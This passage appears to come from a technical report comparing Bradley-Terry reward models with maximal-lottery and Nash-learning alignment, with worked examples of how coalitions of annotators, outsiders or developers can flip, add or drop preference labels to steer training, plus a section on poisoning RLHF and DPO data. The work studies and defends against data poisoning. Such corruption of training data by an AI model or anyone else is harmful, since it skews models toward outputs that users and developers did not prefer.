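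When sampling is uneven, the fitted scores can be better than a count of wins. A strong response that met only strong opponents may have won less often than a mediocre one that met only weak opponents, and the Bradley-Terry model corrects for this if its assumptions hold. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) notes that Borda rankings become ambiguous when some pairs have no comparisons, and that they can then differ from the Bradley-Terry ranking even if the model is true. It also gives cases where a ranking based on a Markov chain reverses the order of two items with clearly different Borda scores. The match with Borda scores therefore depends on both maximum likelihood fitting and even sampling.

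The accuracy of the fit also depends on which pairs annotators compare. According to *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026), earlier work first proved that all the scores converge to their true values together when every pair has comparisons, then extended this result to some densely connected sets of pairs. Guarantees for more general sets of pairs have been harder to prove.

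Real reward-model data differs greatly from the ideal case. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that annotators usually compare a given response with another only once. By contrast, each model on a leaderboard of 130 language models had been in more than 26,000 comparisons on average.

A reward model makes up for this sparsity by using one network to score all responses, so it can't give each response whatever score fits best. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the fitted model can rank two responses in the wrong order even if every annotator agrees about them. The Borda thresholds below are exact for a single prompt with evenly sampled pairs and scores that can be set independently, but they are only a guide for a trained reward model.

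### Labels that involve weak responses

Let a be the response with the highest Borda score and t its closest rival, and count the scores in labels. The effect of reversing one label on the gap between them depends on the pair (own derivation):

- A label for a over t changes the gap by two.
- A label for a over some other response, or for some other response over t, changes it by one.
- A label on a pair that includes neither a nor t does not change it.

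With ten responses, only one pair compares a and t directly, but 16 pairs compare one of them with another response. All of these affect the gap, including those with responses that have no chance of winning.

This gives a coalition more influence when the list is longer. Suppose 1,000 annotators all rank responses a and t above eight poor ones, with 550 putting a first and 450 putting t first. Response a wins 550 + 8,000 = 8,550 comparisons and t wins 8,450. An annotator who prefers t can't improve t's record against a, but she can take eight wins away from a by moving it from second place to last. If 13 annotators do this, response a has 8,446 wins and t has the highest score.

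The same lie wouldn't work against a maximal lottery in this population. Response a would still beat t, and would beat each of the poor responses by 550 to 450, even if all 450 of t's supporters buried it. A coalition of 45 percent therefore can't change the lottery by burying a, although 1.3 percent is enough to choose the reward model's winner (own calculations).

Adding weak responses also reduces the number of people this attack needs. With only one poor response on the list, t's supporters would need a coalition of 101 instead of 13 (own calculation). Padding the list can therefore help an attacker even when the new responses don't change the Borda order by themselves.

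### One profile under both rules

In Kim and colleagues' example with 100 annotators, b is the only weak response, and the coalition's advantage under a reward model is smaller but still large. Some of the 45 annotators who rank t over a over b form the coalition and bury a by reporting t over b over a. Each false report moves one win from a to b and leaves t's score at 1.20.

Response a starts 0.10 ahead, so 10 liars produce a tie and 11 make t the winner. Kim and colleagues calculate the scores only for the case where the whole group lies. The scores for smaller coalitions and all the lotteries in the table are this report's own calculations. The last column gives the value of a below which lying benefits the coalition's members under the lottery, if they value t at 1 and b at 0.

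| Annotators who lie | Borda scores of a, t and b | Reward model's choice | Maximal lottery over a, t and b | Lying pays if a is worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.30, 1.20, 0.50 | a | 1, 0, 0 | – |
| 10 | 1.20, 1.20, 0.60 | a and t tie | 1, 0, 0 | – |
| 11 | 1.19, 1.20, 0.61 | t | 1, 0, 0 | – |
| 24 | 1.06, 1.20, 0.74 | t | 1, 0, 0 | – |
| 26 | 1.04, 1.20, 0.76 | t | 0.81, 0.03, 0.16 | 0.17 |
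| 30 | 1.00, 1.20, 0.80 | t | 0.71, 0.14, 0.14 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.90, 1.20, 0.90 | t | 0.56, 0.33, 0.11 | 0.75 |
| 45 | 0.85, 1.20, 0.95 | t | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.80 |

The lottery doesn't change until b overtakes a, which takes more than 25 liars. Just beyond that point, the lottery is close to (5/6, 0, 1/6), so the coalition has moved a sixth of the probability from its second choice to its last and gained almost nothing for its favourite.

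For the lie to pay, b's false lead over a has to be large enough. If the coalition is a share k of all annotators, this lead is 2k − 0.50, and a member who values a at w gains only if

k > 0.25 + 0.05 · w/(1 − w).

A member who values a at 0.5 needs a coalition of more than 30 percent for the lie to be worthwhile. If members value a at 0.8 or more, the lie isn't worthwhile even if all 45 of them tell it.

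The organiser risks much less against a reward model. With any number of liars from 11 to 45, the reward model chooses t, which every member prefers to the honest result, however much they like a. The outcome is therefore the same if the organiser plans for 45 members and only 26 take part. Under the maximal lottery, the same shortfall leaves most members worse off than if nobody had lied, unless they consider a nearly as bad as b.

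With a KL penalty, a coalition can benefit from giving a reward model false labels even if the coalition has fewer than 11 members. Suppose the starting model gives each response the same probability and the penalty's weight is 0.1. The trained policy then chooses a with probability 0.81 if everyone is honest, 0.67 with five liars and 0.46 with 11. Nearly all the remaining probability goes to t, so even the first few false labels help the coalition (own calculation).

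In this example, an outsider who can edit the file can change the result equally easily under both rules. Flipping six labels from a over t to t over a makes t win that comparison by 51 to 49, so the lottery gives t probability 1. The same six flips change the Borda scores to 1.24 for a and 1.26 for t (own calculation), putting t ahead. The reward model is more vulnerable than the lottery here only to annotators who already prefer t to a.

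### The near-tie under Borda scores

Kim and colleagues' argument against maximal lotteries uses a different population, the near-tie among three groups in which 150 liars out of 3,000 raised t's probability from 0 to 0.8. Under Borda scores, the same coalition can't make t the sole winner.

Counted in labels, the honest scores are 3,045 for a, 3,000 for t and 2,955 for b. Each false report moves one win from a to b (own calculations):

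| Annotators who lie | Wins of a | Wins of t | Wins of b | Reward model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,045 | 3,000 | 2,955 | a |
| 44 | 3,001 | 3,000 | 2,999 | a |
| 45 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | three-way tie |
| 46 | 2,999 | 3,000 | 3,001 | b |
| 150 | 2,895 | 3,000 | 3,105 | b |

No other lie by t's supporters would do better. Each annotator labels each of the three pairs, which makes 9,000 labels, so the three responses always average 3,000 wins. Response t has 3,000, and its supporters can't add to them because they already rank it first. For t to win alone, both other responses would need fewer than 3,000 wins, which is impossible because the total would then be less than 9,000 (own argument).

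The three-way tie is the best outcome t's supporters can get. With equal scores, a KL penalty would leave the policy at the starting model's probabilities. If those are a third each, the outcome is the same as under the maximal lottery with 45 liars. But with one more liar, b, the response these annotators like least, gets the reward model's highest score, while under the lottery additional liars keep raising t's probability.

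The reward model is also harder for an outsider to change in this population. The outsider must flip 23 labels that favour a over t to give t the highest Borda score, compared with 16 to make t the Condorcet winner (own calculation).

### Which margins decide

These examples follow a general pattern for three responses. Let a be the Condorcet winner and write u for its honest lead over b, d for its lead over t, and e for t's lead over b. A coalition that makes up a share k of the annotators ranks t over a over b and buries a. Response t then has the highest Borda score if

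(u + 2d − e)/2 < k < (u + 2e − d)/2.

The lower limit ensures that t overtakes a, and the upper limit ensures that b doesn't overtake t. If the lower limit is negative, t wins without any lies. A value of k can satisfy both limits only if e is larger than d, so t has to beat b by more than it loses to a.

When e is more than 2d, the reward model's lower limit on coalition size is below u/2, the size a coalition must exceed to affect a maximal lottery. When e is between d and 2d, a coalition must be larger than u/2 to make t certain under the reward model, but at that size the maximal lottery would still give t a probability of less than 1/3 (own derivations).

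The table applies this to the two populations above and to the earlier burying example with 30, 30 and 40 annotators.

| Population | u | d | e | Effect of burying on the reward model | Effect on the maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 45 and 25 annotators | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 11 liars make the favourite certain | No effect below 25 liars; the favourite gets 0.40 with all 45 |
| Near-tie of 3,000 annotators | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | A tie with 45 liars; the least favourite wins with more | The favourite gets 0.80 with 150 liars |
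| 30, 30 and 40 annotators | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | The least favourite wins with 26 or more liars | No effect below 10 liars; the favourite gets 0.40 with all 30 |

The last row shows that a reward model can be the harder of the two to manipulate even when no comparison is close. The favourite loses to the Condorcet winner by 70 to 30 and beats the third response by only 60 to 40. If all 30 coalition members lie, the reward model gives them their last choice with certainty (own calculation).

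So neither rule is always harder to manipulate. A coalition does best against a reward model when its favourite narrowly loses to the winner and beats weak responses by a lot. It does best against a maximal lottery when all the relevant margins are small, or when the winner's lead over some third response is small enough to reverse. For an outsider who flips labels between a and t, the Borda gap is d + (u − e)/2 and the lottery's threshold depends on d, so changing the reward model takes fewer flips than changing the lottery if t beats b by more than a does (own derivation).

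Developers can change this comparison by processing the labels before fitting the reward model. Halpern and colleagues report that many deployments first replace the annotators' votes on each pair with the majority's choice. The fitted scores then rank responses by how many majorities they win, as in the Copeland rule. In the 30–45–25 example, 24 liars would then not affect the reward model either, while 26 would create a cycle and leave all three responses with equal scores (own calculation). The developer gains this protection by treating a 51–49 majority the same as a unanimous one.

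### Two votes at the top of a leaderboard

Public leaderboards also use Bradley-Terry scores to rank language models. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest sets of votes whose removal would change which model ranks first.

Trying every possible set of votes would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the score difference between two models, removed the most influential votes, and fitted the scores again. The second fit confirms that each reported change happens. But the estimate can miss combinations of votes that matter only together, so a smaller set than the one they found may exist.

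| Data set | Who judged | Votes or matches removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
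| ATP tennis | – | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The four data sets with "Arena" in their names come from websites where users submit their own prompts. MT-bench has 80 carefully designed questions and only six models, and its human judges were mostly graduate students. The percentages also depend on the size of each data set. Only six matches separate the top two players in the tennis ranking, although it looks robust at 2.2 percent.

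In Chatbot Arena, the top two models were both preview versions of GPT-4. The two decisive votes recorded losses by the runner-up to models ranked far below it. When Huang and colleagues showed the answers to GPT-5.1, it judged the runner-up's answer clearly better both times. Neither comparison involved the leader, so this is a real case in which labels against weak opponents decided the winner.

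Small gaps between scores explain much of the result. After Huang and colleagues removed all the second-placed model's comparisons, changing the leader required deleting 38 votes instead of two. After they removed the models in second to fifth place, it required deleting 63. Random deletions had much less effect. When they deleted a random 1 percent of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials, and in the other data sets it never changed.

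Leaderboards can let models share first place when their confidence intervals overlap, but even then, removing 29 of the 57,477 human votes changed which models were in first place. The intervals did not prevent this because they measure how much scores would vary between random samples, whereas this test removes the votes that matter most in one particular sample.

The study only deleted genuine votes, but reversing the two decisive votes would also have changed the leader (own deduction). Reversing a loss removes it and adds a win, and adding a win for the runner-up can't reduce its lead over another model.

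Adding false votes can have a very different effect from deleting or reversing real ones. A vote's pull on a model's score is the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) minus the win probability predicted by the fitted reward model. Suppose the runner-up has a 95 percent chance of beating a weak model. Deleting a loss to that model removes a downward pull of 0.95, and reversing the loss changes the pull by 1, but adding a false win over the same model contributes only 0.05. An attacker would do better to add wins over the leader, because the chances there are about even and each vote contributes about 0.5 (own calculations).

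Attackers on a real leaderboard usually can't choose which models they compare and may not know which votes are decisive. Huang and colleagues cite work by Min and colleagues in which a few hundred rigged votes, out of about 1.7 million, significantly changed the top rankings. They also cite a case study by Zhao and colleagues in which replacing 10 percent of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. Both results are more direct evidence about false votes, and both required many more than two.

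Someone who cleans the data has more of the power this test assumes. The two Chatbot Arena votes look like mistakes, so a developer could remove them in good faith as low-quality labels. A dishonest developer could give the same reason for removing only the votes that hurt a favoured model.

The 0.003 percent figure does not apply to reward models. A leaderboard pools votes on many prompts into one score per language model, while a reward model has to score individual responses, most of which have very few comparisons. Swapping two nearly equal models at the top of a leaderboard is also weak evidence of how much a trained policy would change.

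The study also doesn't show that a maximal lottery would have produced a more stable leaderboard, because Huang and colleagues tested only Bradley-Terry rankings. The two surprising losses would not have changed the lottery's result as long as the runner-up still beat those weak models overall. But the result would have depended on the direct comparisons between the top models, which could have been just as close.

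## What corrupted comparisons cost a Nash policy

In the near-tie among three groups, 5 percent of the annotators could move 80 percent of the probability to their favourite. This may do little harm, because annotators might like the old and new responses almost equally. The distance a policy moves is, as before, the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is at most 2. The policy's lowest win rate against any opponent, under the annotators' true preferences, measures how much worse it becomes. A maximal lottery computed from honest reports wins at least half the time against every opponent, so any shortfall below one half is due to the false reports.

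### A limit on the lost win rate

Suppose false reports shift every preference share by at most e (a letter that stood for a lead in earlier sections). Write P for the true shares, Q for the reported ones, and p for a maximal lottery computed from Q. Then for any single response y,

P(p over y) ≥ Q(p over y) − e ≥ 1/2 − e.

The left inequality holds because P(p over y) is an average of true shares, each within e of the reported share. The right one holds because p is maximal for the reports. Any opposing policy is a mixture of single responses, so the lower bound of 1/2 − e applies to it too (own derivation). The proof works for any number of responses, with or without a cycle, even if p puts its probability on completely different responses from the honest lottery.

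If every annotator labels every pair, a coalition that makes up a fraction k of the annotators can shift each preference share by at most k, so it can lower the policy's guaranteed win rate by at most k. If the coalition consists of fake accounts, k is their fraction of all accounts, fake and honest.

Some attacks push the lottery's true win rate almost down to the guaranteed minimum. If 550 of 1,000 labels favour w over r, flipping 51 of them puts r ahead by 501 to 499, so e is 0.051. The lottery then always picks r, whose true win rate against w is 0.45, just above the guaranteed 0.449 (own calculation).

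The near-tie example is much further from the limit. With 150 liars among 3,000 annotators, e is 0.05, so the guaranteed win rate is 0.45. The poisoned lottery assigns probability 0.8 to t and 0.1 each to a and b. Under the true preferences, it wins 0.495 of comparisons against a, its strongest opponent. The policy has moved 1.8 out of a possible 2, while its win rate has fallen by half a percentage point (own calculation).

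The loss is this small because it depends on how often the policy produces responses that gained from the lies. If y has positive probability in the poisoned lottery, Q(p over y) is exactly one half, so the loss against y is the average false gain of p's responses against y. A burying attack falsifies only the comparison between a and b, so the loss against a is the coalition's share of the annotators multiplied by b's probability, which here is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. In the near-tie example, b's probability is inversely proportional to the coalition's size, so the loss is 0.005 with either 31 or 500 liars (own derivation).

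Burying harms the policy more when the true preferences are stronger. In the example with groups of 30, 30 and 40 annotators, b beat both a and c when everyone answered honestly, but lies by 30 annotators produced a lottery of 0.4 for a, 0.2 for b and 0.4 for c. That policy's win rate against b is 0.38, which is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 below an even 0.5 (own calculation).

A reward model has no comparable guarantee when the Bradley-Terry model does not fit the true preferences. In the earlier example with a 90–10 majority for a, adding nine worse versions of b gave b the highest Borda score. With eight worse versions, a and b tie with a score of 8.1, and one flipped label is enough to put b ahead. A policy trained to maximise the score without a KL penalty then always gives b, even though b loses to a by 90 to 10. The maximal lottery still gives a (own calculation).

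### Harm that a win rate can miss

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) criticises Nash learning for relying on win rates, which are averages. A response that some people strongly like and others strongly dislike can have the same win rate as one that everybody finds acceptable. A policy that occasionally gives a catastrophic answer can also have the same win rate as one that never does.

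The guarantee of 1/2 − e has the same weakness. If an attack lowers the overall win rate by two percentage points, the whole drop could come from a small group of users. The true preferences are also only what honest annotators would report. If they can't tell a correct answer from a subtly false one, the two are nearly tied, and an attacker can replace the correct answer with the false one while barely changing the win rate (own argument).

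### Hedging against false reports

A developer who knows roughly how large e could be can improve on the ordinary lottery by mixing responses. Suppose w beats r in 0.51 of reported comparisons, but the true share could be 0.05 higher or lower. The ordinary lottery always chooses w, which might win only 0.46 of comparisons against r. Choosing w with probability 0.6 and r with probability 0.4 wins at least 0.476 of comparisons against either response, whether the reports overstate or understate w's share (own calculation).

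Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) develop this idea into a training method in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*. They call a policy's reliance on slim majorities "fragile consensus". In their game, the opponent chooses a competing policy and also changes the preference shares, within a single budget shared across all the pairs for a prompt.

The test of the method used 60 synthetic prompts, each with a cycle among three responses. In each cycle, one majority was between 51.5 and 54 percent, and the other two were between 75 and 90 percent. The three training budgets could move a single evenly split pair to about 72, 81 or 91 percent (own calculation). When the test budget matched the training budget, hedging raised the worst-case value of the KL-regularised game by 0.016, 0.031 and 0.049 over an ordinary Nash policy.

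Training a policy for a large attack can make it worse if the real attack is small. The policy trained for the largest budget did worse than the ordinary Nash policy on all 60 prompts when the test budget was an eighth as large.

A larger experiment used 8,000 prompts based on film reviews and three simulated groups of annotators, who preferred detailed, short or balanced answers. Ahmed and colleagues trained on an equal mix of the groups and then varied the mix. In every tabulated setting of the training and test budgets, the hedged policy beat the ordinary one under at least 76.6 percent of the alternative mixes, averaged over the prompts. This figure measures how often the hedged policy was ahead, but not by how much. The experiment also tested a change in who the annotators are, not an attack designed to exploit the policy.

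### How far a regularised policy moves

Without a KL penalty, no limit below 2 applies to the movement, because an arbitrarily small e can reverse a near-tie. A penalty of weight τ does set a limit. It follows from the earlier formula for the regularised game's equilibrium π, which, as Horwitz and colleagues explain, is unique:

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(P(y over π)/τ) / Z,

where π₀ is the starting model and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Let π′ be the equilibrium for the reported shares Q, and let D be the summed absolute difference between π and π′. Then D is at most e/τ (own derivation from known steps):

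1. Take logarithms of the formulas for π and π′ and subtract one from the other. The starting model cancels out, which leaves log π(y) − log π′(y) = [P(y over π) − Q(y over π′)]/τ plus a constant.
2. Multiply both sides by π(y) − π′(y) and add up over all responses. The constant disappears because both policies sum to 1. The left side becomes KL(π‖π′) + KL(π′‖π), the KL divergence between the policies in both directions. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the same identity to study how fast training converges.
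3. On the right side, split P(y over π) − Q(y over π′) into P(y over π) − P(y over π′), which reflects the change of opponent, and P(y over π′) − Q(y over π′), which reflects the false reports. The change of opponent contributes nothing to the sum, because P(x over y) and P(y over x) always add up to 1. The false reports contribute at most e·D/τ.
4. Pinsker's inequality states that a KL divergence is at least half the square of the summed absolute difference. The left side is therefore at least D², so D² ≤ e·D/τ, and D ≤ e/τ.

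Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, also prove that the shift in the policy, D, is at most a constant multiple of the error in the preferences, e. Because D cannot exceed 2, the bound is informative only if e is less than 2τ. At τ = 0.05, the value Ahmed and colleagues used in their synthetic test, the bound is uninformative for attacks that shift a share by 0.1 or more.

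The table shows the near-tie example with 150 liars, assuming for cases with a penalty that the starting model gives each response a probability of one third (own calculations).

| τ | Honest policy over a, t and b | Poisoned policy over a, t and b | Distance moved | Bound e/τ | True win rate against a, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | 1.80 | – | 0.500, 0.495 |
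| 0.01 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 0.09, 0.47, 0.44 | 0.84 | 5 | 0.497, 0.493 |
| 0.1 | 0.35, 0.33, 0.32 | 0.29, 0.34, 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 0.495, 0.495 |

At τ = 0.1 the policy hardly moves, but even the honest policy wins only 0.495 of comparisons against a. In this example, a penalty strong enough to hold the policy in place lowers the win rate about as much as the attack does without a penalty. But it removes most of the coalition's incentive to lie, because t gains only 0.003 and lying benefits only members who value a below about 0.05 (with t worth 1 and b worth 0).

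At τ = 0.1, the most probable response after the attack is b, which also has the highest Borda score after 150 lies. The two match because a strongly regularised policy stays close to the starting model, so a response's win rate against the policy is close to its average preference share against the starting model's responses, which is a kind of Borda score.

Koriyama and Liang find a similar pattern during training. When the preferences contain almost no cycles, the first step of a common algorithm for Nash learning gives approximately the policy of a reward model whose scores are these averages. Cycles affect the policy only from the second step on. A developer who stops after one step therefore gets a policy with roughly the same weaknesses as one based on Borda scores (own deduction).

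A penalty also weakens the win-rate guarantee. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* measures a policy's shortfall in the regularised game, where both players are penalised for departing from the starting model. That shortfall is still at most e, but the plain win rate against a single response y can fall below 1/2 − e by up to τ·log(1/π₀(y)). For a response that the starting model would write one time in a million, this extra drop is up to about 0.14 at τ = 0.01, so the policy could lose to a rare but better answer even without an attack (own derivation).

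### Near-unanimous preferences

A regularised reward-trained policy has a similar formula, with the fitted score r(y) in place of the win rate and its own penalty weight b:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/b).

The two methods are easiest to compare with only two responses, w and r, that are equally likely under the starting model. Let P be the share of annotators who prefer w. The log-odds of w, meaning the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of r, are

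- (P − 1/2)/τ for the Nash policy,
- logit(P)/b for the reward-trained policy, where logit(P) = log(P/(1 − P)).

Near an even split, logit(P) is about 4(P − 1/2), so setting b = 4τ makes the two policies almost the same there. They differ when nearly everyone agrees (own calculations):

| Share preferring w | Nash log-odds, times τ | Reward-model log-odds, times τ | Effect of a small change in the share on the reward model's log-odds, relative to Nash |
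|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.6 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 1.15 | 25 |

If four flipped labels out of 100 lower P from 0.99 to 0.95, the log-odds against the unpopular response r fall by 0.04/τ under the Nash policy and by 0.41/τ, about ten times as much, under the reward-trained policy. With τ = 0.1, the probability of r rises from 0.0074 to 0.011 under the Nash policy, and from 0.00001 to 0.0006, about 60 times its original value, under the reward-trained policy.

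The reward-trained policy is therefore far more sensitive in relative terms, but it produces r less often both before and after the attack. The Nash log-odds cannot exceed 1/(2τ), so at τ = 0.1 the Nash policy still produces r about once in 150 answers even if every annotator rejects r. If r is dangerous, this minimum rate could matter more than the Nash policy's lower sensitivity to false labels.

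The Nash policy is less sensitive than the reward-trained policy near unanimity because its payoffs are preference shares, not because it comes from a game. Koriyama and Liang also consider a game whose payoffs are the logits of the shares. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the equilibrium of that game is exactly the reward-trained policy. A developer who switched to logit payoffs would therefore lose the lower sensitivity (own deduction).

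### Learning algorithms with a corruption budget

So far we have taken e as given and assumed that the policy is the exact equilibrium for the reported shares. Learning theory instead studies how well an algorithm can do with limited data, some of which an adversary has corrupted.

Research on dueling bandits considers a learner that picks two options in each round and sees which one wins. Its regret in a round is the amount by which the best option's average share against the two picks exceeds one half. Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, assume K options, fixed true preferences and a Condorcet winner. The adversary has a total corruption budget C. Over T rounds, they bound the expected regret by

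the sum of (4 log T + 12)/Δ over the other options + 2C + smaller terms,

where Δ is half the winner's margin over an option. The best previous bound, by Agarwal and colleagues, multiplied C by K²/Δ for the smallest gap Δ. With ten options, 60–40 majorities and a million rounds, a budget of 10,000 gives a total regret of at most about 26,000, or 0.026 per round. The earlier bound's corruption term alone would exceed the number of rounds, even before any constant factor (own calculation).

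The budget C counts every corrupted outcome between the winner and another option in a round, including those for pairs the learner did not pick, so it can differ from the number of false labels.

The algorithm is close to Nash learning because, as Saha and Gaillard note, the learner can draw both options from a single distribution, which amounts to self-play. They prove a bound of 4√(KT) + 1 that does not require a Condorcet winner and holds even if the preferences change every round. If the true preferences are fixed and the adversary shifts the shares by at most e per round, the average of the learner's distributions should therefore have an expected win rate of at least 1/2 − e − 4√(K/T) − 1/T against any option. With ten options and a million rounds, learning lowers this guarantee by about 0.013, in addition to the reduction of e (own deduction).

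Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, study an adversary who sees the chosen pair and the honest label before deciding whether to flip it. Their learner assumes that each option has a reward that is a weighted sum of d known features, which rules out cycles. It gives less weight to comparisons about which it is uncertain, so that a few false labels in sparse data can't mislead it as much. Ignoring logarithms, the regret is at most of order

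d√T/κ + dC/κ,

where C is the number of flips and κ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward differences into preference shares. They prove that no algorithm can improve on this in general.

The slope of the Bradley-Terry curve at a share P is P(1 − P), which is 0.25 at an even split and about 0.01 at 0.99, the same ratio of 25 as in the table above. For this curve, a second algorithm by Di and colleagues removes κ from the term with √T, but κ remains in the term with C because the adversary can save its flips for near-unanimous comparisons.

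The learner also requires C as an input. If C is unknown, the developer sets a tolerance instead, and the regret may grow in proportion to T once the number of flips exceeds it. With a tolerance of √T, the corruption term is no larger than the regret without corruption, but over a million rounds this allows only 1,000 false labels, or 0.1 percent (own calculation).

Language models often learn offline instead, from a fixed data set. Mandal, Nika and colleagues (2025) study this setting in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. They let an adversary corrupt a fraction ε of the comparisons by flipping labels or changing the descriptions of the behaviour that annotators compared. Their method finds all the reward functions that are plausible given the data, then picks a policy that does well even under the least favourable one.

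Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, report that this approach first gave an error of order ε^(1/4) and a different optimisation method improved it to √ε. They extend the work to n agents, such as autonomous vehicles, that act in a shared environment. Each agent has its own Bradley-Terry reward, which is a weighted sum of features. They measure the Nash gap, the total the agents could gain if each changed its own policy while the others kept theirs.

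The bound on the gap depends on which behaviour the data covers. If the data covers every direction in the space of features, the corruption adds an error of order n·ε^(1−o(1)), which is nearly proportional to ε. If it covers only an equilibrium and the ways a single agent could depart from it, the error is of order n·√ε. The methods that achieve these two bounds take too long to run in practice, so Nika and colleagues also give a faster method for a weaker kind of equilibrium, with an error of order √ε.

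A square-root bound improves slowly as the data gets cleaner. Reducing the corruption a hundredfold, from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, lowers √ε only by a factor of 10, from 0.1 to 0.01 (own calculation). These figures leave out constants that can be large, so they are not predictions of the actual loss.

| Work | Who learns | Assumption about preferences | Cost of corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and Gaillard | One learner, which can play itself | A Condorcet winner | 2C in total regret |
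| Di and colleagues | One learner choosing pairs | One reward function | Order dC/κ in total regret |
| Mandal and colleagues | One policy trained on a reward | One reward function | Order √ε |
| Nika and colleagues | Several agents in one environment | One reward function per agent | Order n·ε^(1−o(1)) or n·√ε |

Only the work by Saha and Gaillard studies something like a single policy playing itself. The equilibrium in the multi-agent work is between agents with different goals, so its bounds don't directly apply to a Nash policy for a language model. None of the four results covers a regularised Nash policy that a developer trains offline on corrupted, cyclic preferences.

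### Errors that spread to other prompts

The guarantee of 1/2 − e applies to one prompt, where e is the largest error on any pair of responses to that prompt. An attacker can therefore make e large by concentrating false labels on a few prompts and on a single pair of responses to each. With ten responses and equal numbers of labels on all 45 pairs, 1 percent of a prompt's labels is 45 percent of the labels on one pair. Flipping those labels could replace a Condorcet winner with a response that truly wins only about 5 percent of comparisons against it (own calculation).

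A learned preference model complicates this because it uses the same parameters to predict preferences on many prompts. Suppose 100 prompts concern one company, each has 100 labels, and critical answers beat flattering ones by 60 to 40 on all of them. Suppose also, as an extreme case, that the model predicts the same share of labels for critical answers on every prompt. If an attacker flips 30 labels against the critical answers on each of 40 prompts, that predicted share falls from 0.60 to 0.48. The flattering answers now win on all 100 prompts, including the 60 the attacker did not touch.

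The same sharing protects the developer against a smaller attack. If the attacker flips 30 labels on only 20 prompts, the predicted share falls to 0.54 and critical answers still win on every prompt. If each prompt had its own maximal lottery, the lotteries for those 20 prompts would have changed (own calculations).

With a learned model, Q in the proof stands for the model's predictions, so e includes ordinary prediction errors as well as the effects of false labels. Only errors on responses that the trained policy produces matter. Training favours responses that the model overrates, so these errors may be larger than the average error on a test set. A developer can check this by asking trusted annotators to compare the trained policy's responses with those of other policies, which measures the true win rate directly.

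## Poisoning experiments on language models

Only experiments can show what percentage of false labels changes a real language model, and most use one of two training methods. One is the reward-model pipeline, usually with a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The other is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the policy π directly on the comparisons. DPO still relies on the Bradley-Terry model, with β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)) as the score of a response y, where π₀ is the starting model and β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from it.

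### Forcing a chosen policy

In their 2025 work on policy teaching, Nika and colleagues calculate how many false comparisons an attacker must add to make the trained policy match a target. When the policy is trained through a reward model, the honest comparisons pull the fitted scores away from the target, and the false ones must cancel that pull. A false comparison has little effect once the model predicts its label. If the target scores put the falsely preferred response ahead by x, the comparison cancels x/(1 + exp(x)) of the pull, which is never more than about 0.28. The number of false comparisons needed is therefore at least the total honest pull divided by 0.28.

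The pull is a sum over all n honest comparisons, so the upper limits that Nika and colleagues prove grow in proportion to n. These limits show that adding a number of comparisons proportional to n is enough, but an attacker may need fewer, and needs none if the honest data already favours the target. Yang and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they summarise it as showing that an attacker needs to add a number of comparisons proportional to the original data.

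For DPO, Nika and colleagues also prove a lower limit, of roughly

λ·(distance between the target and the starting model)²/0.28 − n,

where λ is the weight of a penalty on the policy's parameters, and the distance is between the two sets of parameters. They conclude that DPO becomes harder to attack, relative to the reward-model pipeline, as the target moves further from the starting model. With λ = 1 and 42,537 honest comparisons, the size of a data set used in several experiments below, the limit is above zero only if the distance exceeds about 109 (own calculation). At shorter distances it gives no information.

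Part of the difference between the methods also comes from what λ penalises. If the reward model and the policy use the same features, both methods fit the same Bradley-Terry curve to the same labels, but λ penalises policy parameters in DPO and reward parameters in the other method. With no honest data, the same λ and β = 0.1, forcing a given target takes about 100 times as many false comparisons under DPO. Multiplying λ by β² for DPO removes this difference (own derivation). The theory therefore gives little reason to expect either method to be safer in practice.

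Yang and colleagues studied flipped labels instead of added ones, also under DPO, with a simple policy that weights fixed features. In this setting, each flip changes the gradient, the direction in which training moves the policy, by an amount that doesn't depend on the current policy. An attacker can therefore calculate the effect of any set of flips in advance. In tests on the Stanford Human Preferences data set, they flipped 7 of 50 labels (14 percent) and 10 of 401 (2.5 percent). The smaller test moved the policy by 0.224, on the scale where the maximum is 2. They chose which labels to flip first and then set the resulting policy as the target, so these percentages are not the minimum needed to reach a target chosen independently.

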